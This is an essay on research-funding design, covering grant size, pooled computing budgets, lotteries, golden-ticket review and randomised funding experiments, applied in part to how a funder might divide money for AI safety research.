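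A small share of scientists produce a large share of the important work, and past performance predicts future performance well. Hicks and Katz (2011) argue that funders spread money more evenly than these differences justify, because they dislike inequality. A Japanese study in the same review found instead that funding was distributed more unequally than papers.

Centre-of-excellence programmes, which give selected groups large sums for several years, have had mixed results. In Japan, such funding was associated with more papers in four of eight fields. A study of 12 Scandinavian centres found that groups already at the top gained less from the money and status than groups with less recognition. If this holds more widely, funders making large grants should look for strong teams that are short of money rather than the most famous ones.

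### The case for dispersal

Fortin and Currie describe each grant holder as an experiment. If a small project has a 5 per cent chance of an important discovery, ten independent projects have a 40 per cent chance of at least one. A single project with ten times the money would need a 40 per cent chance to match them. The comparison holds only if each small project is large enough to have a real chance and the ten are not all trying the same thing.

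Spreading money across more grants also makes sense if reviewers cannot tell which good proposals will turn out best. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* examined grants that reviewers had placed in the top 20 per cent. If NIH had funded only the better-scoring half of these, a grant that later ranked in the top half for citations would have had a 58 per cent chance of being selected, compared with 50 per cent if NIH had chosen at random. Because the study covered only highly rated proposals, it does not show whether reviewers can recognise weak ones.

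Dividing a budget into more grants keeps more people in research, including younger scientists whose records cannot yet compete with those of established ones. It also leaves fewer scientists running teams so big that they spend their days managing. But someone must review and administer every award. A 2007 survey cited by Mairesse and colleagues found that professors with American federal grants spent 42 per cent of their research time on administration. Smaller grants could increase that burden unless the funder also simplifies its applications and reports.

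A direct test would be better than more correlations. Good Science Project's *Should We Limit the Number of Grants Per Researcher?* argues that the evidence behind proposals for a cap shows only correlation, and that papers and citations are poor measures of what people want from science. It suggests that NIH, which is large enough, run a randomised experiment. A lottery could decide the size of each grant as well as who receives one. NIH could then compare what the larger grants added with what the same money achieved when more people shared it.

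## How should a funder divide money for AI safety research?

For most AI safety research, a funder would probably do best to give medium-sized awards and keep a separate shared budget for computing. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from other sciences. It is less relevant to projects that rely heavily on the newest AI systems, since each project may need several million dollars.

Two lessons from other sciences should also apply to AI safety research. Reviewers struggle to predict which of several good proposals will turn out best, and a team's second million dollars usually adds less than its first. The dollar thresholds are less useful because they date from years when researchers spent little on AI.

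### What AI use does to the minimum grant

In October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at list prices, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Over a year of 230 working days, that comes to about $550,000. A $1 million grant over three years provides about $333,000 a year, which also has to cover salaries.

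In the earlier illustration, with an elasticity of 0.5, the best grant was twice a project's minimum cost of $150,000. The table adds three years of AI use and computing to that minimum. Only the last two rows use OpenAI's figure, and the other amounts are invented.

| Kind of project | AI use and computing | Minimum cost | Best grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | $10,000 | $160,000 | $320,000 |
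| Experiments on small models | $30,000 | $180,000 | $360,000 |
| One researcher using agents at a quarter of OpenAI's rate | $414,000 | $564,000 | $1.1 million |
| One researcher using agents at OpenAI's full rate | $1.66 million | $1.8 million | $3.6 million |

Grants of roughly the traditional size are enough for a project on the mathematics of safe control or on trojans in a small open model, but not for one that runs teams of frontier agents for days at a time.

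The last row probably overstates what a university team needs. OpenAI needn't pay list prices for its own models, and its researchers are much more expensive than academics. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* puts yearly pay at roughly $50,000 for postdoctoral researchers and over $30 million for the biggest stars. An agent that saves a fifth of a researcher's time is worth $200,000 a year if the researcher costs $1 million, but only $10,000 if the researcher costs $50,000. It would therefore make sense for a university to buy fewer agents and hire more people.

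OpenAI's staff value the agents, though. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. This reflects what staff think the agents are worth, which may differ from what the agents add to the research. Some researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgement.

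Any fixed allowance for AI use will also soon be out of date. Emberson measured use at list prices in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. If that pace continued for three more months, use would be eight times as high, while NSF's target for deciding on a proposal is six months. A funder could instead set the allowance when the project starts and revise it every year.

Theory is cheap to fund now, but it may become more expensive. In October, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, and theorists without such tools may fall behind. Theorists who use them would also need time to check the results. OpenAI withdrew three of its manuscripts a day after releasing them because of a sign error.

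### Shared computing instead of larger grants

A funder can keep grants small and pay for computing from a common pool. This saves money when nobody knows in advance which projects will need the most. Suppose each of ten projects expects to need $200,000 of computing, with a standard deviation of $150,000. If needs follow a normal distribution, a project with its own budget must hold this much to be 97.5 per cent sure of having enough:

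$200,000 + 1.96 × $150,000 = $494,000

Ten such budgets come to $4.9 million. If the projects' needs are independent, a single pool offers the same assurance for much less:

10 × $200,000 + 1.96 × $150,000 × √10 ≈ $2.9 million

Pooling saves less if teams' needs rise together, for example when a new model comes out and every team wants to test it. A pool also doesn't make heavy use affordable for everyone. At the OpenAI median, $5 million would cover nine researchers for one year.

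Some funders already share resources in this way. NSF paid for a common platform for examining language models, and the UK AI Security Institute can add computing time to its alignment grants. But researchers may have to apply separately for the grant and the computing time, and a project can stall if the second application fails. Computing credits from AI companies save public money but leave researchers dependent on the companies whose models they may want to criticise.

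### Many awards or one institute

NSF is giving three new Science and Technology Centers $90 million over five years, or about $30 million each. The money for one center would pay for about 30 awards the size of NSF's first Safe Learning-Enabled Systems grants.

The strongest reason to prefer an institute is that some work needs a permanent team. University grants are a poor way to employ software engineers for years, and a doctoral student has little reason to maintain a testing tool after the paper comes out. Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposed 25 independent research organisations for AI in science, each receiving $10 million to $50 million a year for seven years, for a total of $1.75 billion to $8.75 billion. He told the American Institute of Physics that the size and flexibility of the awards are both "key".

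Researchers disagree about what the AI safety problem is, which gives funders a particular reason to spread their money across many teams. Thirty teams can work on several versions of the problem at once, while a single institute would probably settle on one, such as how to prove that machines stay within safe limits or how to control agents that might deceive people. A new institute may also hire people who already work on safety elsewhere, in which case it adds less research than one would expect from its budget.

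### Choosing between good proposals

Most funders rank proposals by reviewers' average scores. Critics say this favours cautious ideas that nobody dislikes. One remedy is a "golden ticket", which lets a single reviewer advance a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has given its reviewers golden tickets since 2017, and NSF proposes trials in its budget request for fiscal 2027.

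Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, tested the idea on 10,625 papers that a leading machine-learning conference rejected between 2017 and 2024. The conference publishes every reviewer's scores, and many rejected papers later appear elsewhere and are cited. Wang asked which papers the conference should have chosen if it had accepted 10 per cent more. One rule chose the rejected papers with the highest average scores. Another imitated a golden ticket by choosing papers with a large gap between their highest and second-highest scores, after allowing for the average score and the number of reviewers.

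Two years later, the papers with the best average review scores ranked 7.75 percentile points higher for citations than those with only one enthusiastic reviewer (95 per cent interval 4.35 to 11.09). The difference is modest, about 0.3 standard deviations. Papers with only one enthusiastic reviewer did no better than papers chosen by lottery, to within five percentile points.

These papers are closer to AI safety than the medical grants in most studies of peer review. But reviewers of a finished paper can see results that reviewers of a proposal have to guess. The test also used scores in place of real tickets, and a reviewer with only one ticket may save it for a case where they know something their scores do not reflect. Wang measured average citations, while supporters of golden tickets hope for rare breakthroughs. Wang also could not verify a citation record for about 30 per cent of the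 rejected papers.

The study therefore supports going further down the existing ranking as the default for a funder with money left over. The Alignment Project could have done this by funding some of the 41 shortlisted teams it rejected. Real grants provide some evidence for this approach too. The 2009 stimulus grants for heart, lung and blood research did about as well per dollar as ordinary grants, even though 165 of them had missed the usual cutoff.

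The case for lotteries is stronger for applications near the funding line than for all applications. Wang cites an Australian study that simulated drawing different reviewers for the same 2,705 applications. Of the 620 that won funding, 59 per cent would have lost with some sets of reviewers, and only 9 per cent of all the applications won with every set. New Zealand's Health Research Council already uses a lottery in one of its schemes, after peer reviewers have removed weak proposals, and applicants favour it by about two to one.

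In Wang's data, selecting by average score beat a lottery by 6.6 percentile points, but that lottery drew from all rejected papers, including the worst. The gap would probably be much smaller for a lottery among nearly tied proposals, which would also spare reviewers from arguing over differences they cannot measure.

A fourth method lets a programme director decide. At ARPA-E, the US government's agency for advanced energy research, directors tend to choose proposals that reviewers disagree about, and Wang cites a study that found no significant harm to projects' short-term performance. A funder that hires directors with deep knowledge of AI may not need golden tickets, but its decisions depend heavily on those few people.

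### Moving money between researchers

The choice of recipients may matter more than the size of their grants. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) estimates that dividing existing money better among American professors could raise scientific output as much as an extra $14 billion a year would.

They did not count papers. They used a survey of professors at about 150 American universities and colleges, which asked how much salary each would give up for more research money or fewer administrative duties. In the simplest version of their method, someone produces *α* units of output from each unit of input and values each unit of output at *p*. One more unit of input is then worth *pα* to them, so their willingness to pay reveals their productivity:

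*α* = willingness to pay ÷ *p*

The full model adds researchers' time, leisure and fundraising. The median professor would pay 10 cents for an extra dollar of research funding. Within broad fields, the professor at the 90th percentile appeared about 52 times as productive as the one at the 10th. The model's best allocation more than doubled output without increasing the total budget. Matching that by giving everyone more money would require total research budgets to grow by about 41 per cent, or $60,000 a year per professor.

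Bertolotti and colleagues call their results plausible upper bounds. The professors answered hypothetical questions, so their answers reflect how productive they believe they are. An overconfident researcher would look like a productive one who is underfunded.

The study also gives little support to either concentrating money on fewer researchers or spreading it more evenly. In the best allocation, the spread of budgets narrowed by about a fifth, and inequality in guaranteed funding hardly changed. Most of the gain came from giving the money to different people. Those people are hard to identify, because rank, publication record and personal characteristics together explained little of the difference between researchers' actual funding and what the model would give them. Researchers with more grants and publications tended to have slightly too much money, and women had about $10,000 a year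 too little.

A safety funder cannot simply repeat the survey, because applicants would exaggerate if their answers affected their grants. It could instead make small awards first and use the results to decide which teams get more. With $30 million, it might give 40 teams $250,000 each, then divide the remaining $20 million among the ten that did best. This would favour projects with quick results, so the funder would have to judge slower ones by something other than finished papers.

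### Speed and scrutiny

OpenAI's agents completed 23 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in March 2026 and 46 per cent in October, although researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. So a proposal to study what agents can do may be out of date by the time a careful review ends.

The cost of waiting depends on how long the research stays useful. If its value halves every *h* months, a delay of *d* months loses this share:

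1 − 2<sup>−*d*/*h*</sup>

NSF aims to decide on proposals within six months, which is four and a half months longer than the six weeks Coefficient Giving promises for career grants. If a study of current models lost half its value every 18 months, that delay would reduce its value by 16 per cent, and the longer review would be worthwhile only if it picked projects that were at least 19 per cent better on average. A mathematical result with a half-life of ten years would lose less than 3 per cent. These half-lives are invented, but the calculation suggests that a funder should review the two kinds of work on different timetables.

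Fast decisions make it harder for newcomers to enter the field, because a programme officer with a few days to decide will rely more on people they already know. A mistake on a $10 million institute also wastes much more money than one on a $100,000 grant, so a funder can reasonably take longer over large requests.

How quickly a team can act after receiving an award also matters. ExecutiveGov reports that NSF expects the independent teams in its X-Labs programme to make decisions "in days not weeks" and to control their own staffing and spending. A safety team with similar freedom could move money from a vacant post to computing as soon as a new model appeared.

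### Neglected topics or current models

The Federation of American Scientists urged NSF to support research that industry may neglect and to focus on large general-purpose models. These aims can conflict, because companies study their own models more than anyone else and have much better access to them.

A funder can compare topics by multiplying the value of a project in each by the chance that nobody else would do it. Suppose a new way to stop a chatbot from ignoring instructions is worth 100 units, but there is a 70 per cent chance that a company will develop it anyway. The grant then adds 30 units. A theory of when safety tests can be trusted might be worth 50 units, but if the chance of a company producing it is 10 per cent, the grant adds 45.

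The weakness of this method is that researchers may neglect a topic because it is unpromising. Theory that ignores current models may also not apply to any real system. Independent checks of companies' safety claims avoid both problems, because the checks concern current models, and companies have little reason to pay for unwelcome results. Replication has similar advantages. The Rundown AI expects checking to take up more of researchers' time as AI agents produce more results, and many replications would fit within a small grant.

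### Thirty million dollars, two ways

Suppose a funder has $30 million and can make 30 three-year awards of $1 million, make eight awards of $3.75 million, or give the whole sum to one institute. The table compares these options using the earlier formula for projects with a minimum cost, on the assumption that all teams are equally capable. In each row, the best option scores 100.

| Minimum cost and elasticity | 30 awards | 8 awards | One institute |
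|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000, *b* = 0.5 | 100 | 55 | 20 |
| $150,000, *b* = 0.9 | 100 | 98 | 82 |
| $1.8 million, *b* = 0.5 | 0 | 100 | 48 |
| $1.8 million, *b* = 0.9 | 0 | 72 | 100 |

The institute scores highest only if projects are both expensive to start and subject to very slowly diminishing returns. Thirty awards are best for cheap projects at either elasticity, but achieve nothing if every project needs $1.8 million. A funder who did not know which row applied would be safest with eight awards, which never score below 55. In practice, applicants can say what their projects need, so the funder could give theorists $300,000 and teams that run many agents $4 million.

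Differences in researchers' ability could change the answer. In the first row, the institute would match the 30 awards if its researchers were five times as productive as the average team. In the second row, they would need to be 22 per cent more productive. The estimates by Bertolotti and colleagues make a fivefold difference conceivable, but also suggest that funders would struggle to identify researchers that productive.

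The table also leaves out the cost of applying. At the Alignment Project's success rate, 30 awards would require about 400 applications. If each took two weeks, applicants would spend about 17 working years on them. At $100,000 a year, that time would cost $1.7 million, equal to nearly 6 per cent of the fund. A short first-stage application would reduce this cost.

### Experiments that could settle the matter

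NSF may soon be able to test some of these choices. On 8 October 2026, it said it was establishing an Office of Metascience (research on how science works) to test new ways to review and fund research. NSF promised to publish the office's experiments and findings, but had not yet advertised for a leader. Stone (2026), the official performing the NSF director's duties, also promised better measurement of how NSF evaluates and supports research, in a letter titled *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*.

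Faherty (2026) concludes in *New Science's Report on the NSF* that nobody can properly judge most proposed reforms of the agency, because there are too few experiments and no widely accepted measure of research quality.

NSF's X-Labs programme, launched in May 2026, tests the use of large grants. NSF plans to spend $1.5 billion on it over a decade. Selected teams receive up to $1.5 million for nine months of planning, then $10 million to $50 million a year for two to three years, according to R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered*. In *A New Model for Science Funding* (Ruiz, 2026), Adam Russell, who runs X-Labs, describes the approach as betting on teams instead of projects. He argues that funders should try many methods because they can't predict which they will need.

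The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* presents X-Labs as an experiment, but the experiment has no control group of similar teams with ordinary grants, and there will be few labs to compare. Over three years, $1.5 billion would pay for 50 labs at the lowest funding rate or ten at the highest.

None of the three topics that NSF added in September is AI safety. The closest is AI for physical systems, such as robots. The programme's purpose is also not well suited to research that companies neglect, because NSF wants the labs to develop technology until private investors are ready to take over.

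A proper test of grant size could start with 60 safety proposals that reviewers rate about equally. A lottery would give 20 of them $1 million, another 20 $500,000 and the rest nothing, at a total cost of $30 million. If returns diminish, the first $500,000 should add more than the second. Let *m*<sub>0</sub>, *m*<sub>½</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> be the average results of the groups with nothing, half a million and a million. The funder would estimate

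(*m*<sub>½</sub> − *m*<sub>0</sub>) − (*m*<sub>1</sub> − *m*<sub>½</sub>) = 2*m*<sub>½</sub> − *m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>

If results within each group have a standard deviation of *σ*, the margin of error is

1.96 × *σ* × √(6/20) ≈ 1.07*σ*

Only a very large difference would be detectable. Reducing the margin to 0.2*σ* would take about 1,700 proposals, more than twice the number the Alignment Project received. NSF could reach that number across all its subjects, since it makes thousands of awards a year, but a safety fund would have to combine many rounds or join with other funders.

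Golden tickets, which let a reviewer rescue a proposal that would otherwise be rejected, would be easier to test. Each reviewer would name one proposal, and a lottery would choose half of them for funding. The funder would spend the same amount on the proposals with the next-best average scores, then compare the results of the two groups. Comparing the lottery's winners with its losers would show how much the funding itself helped.

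Testing the effect of extra computing would cost even less, because the funder could add it to existing grants. It could offer a random half of its grantees $100,000 each in computing and compare the two groups' results after a year. In all these experiments, judges who don't know which teams received the money should assess the results.
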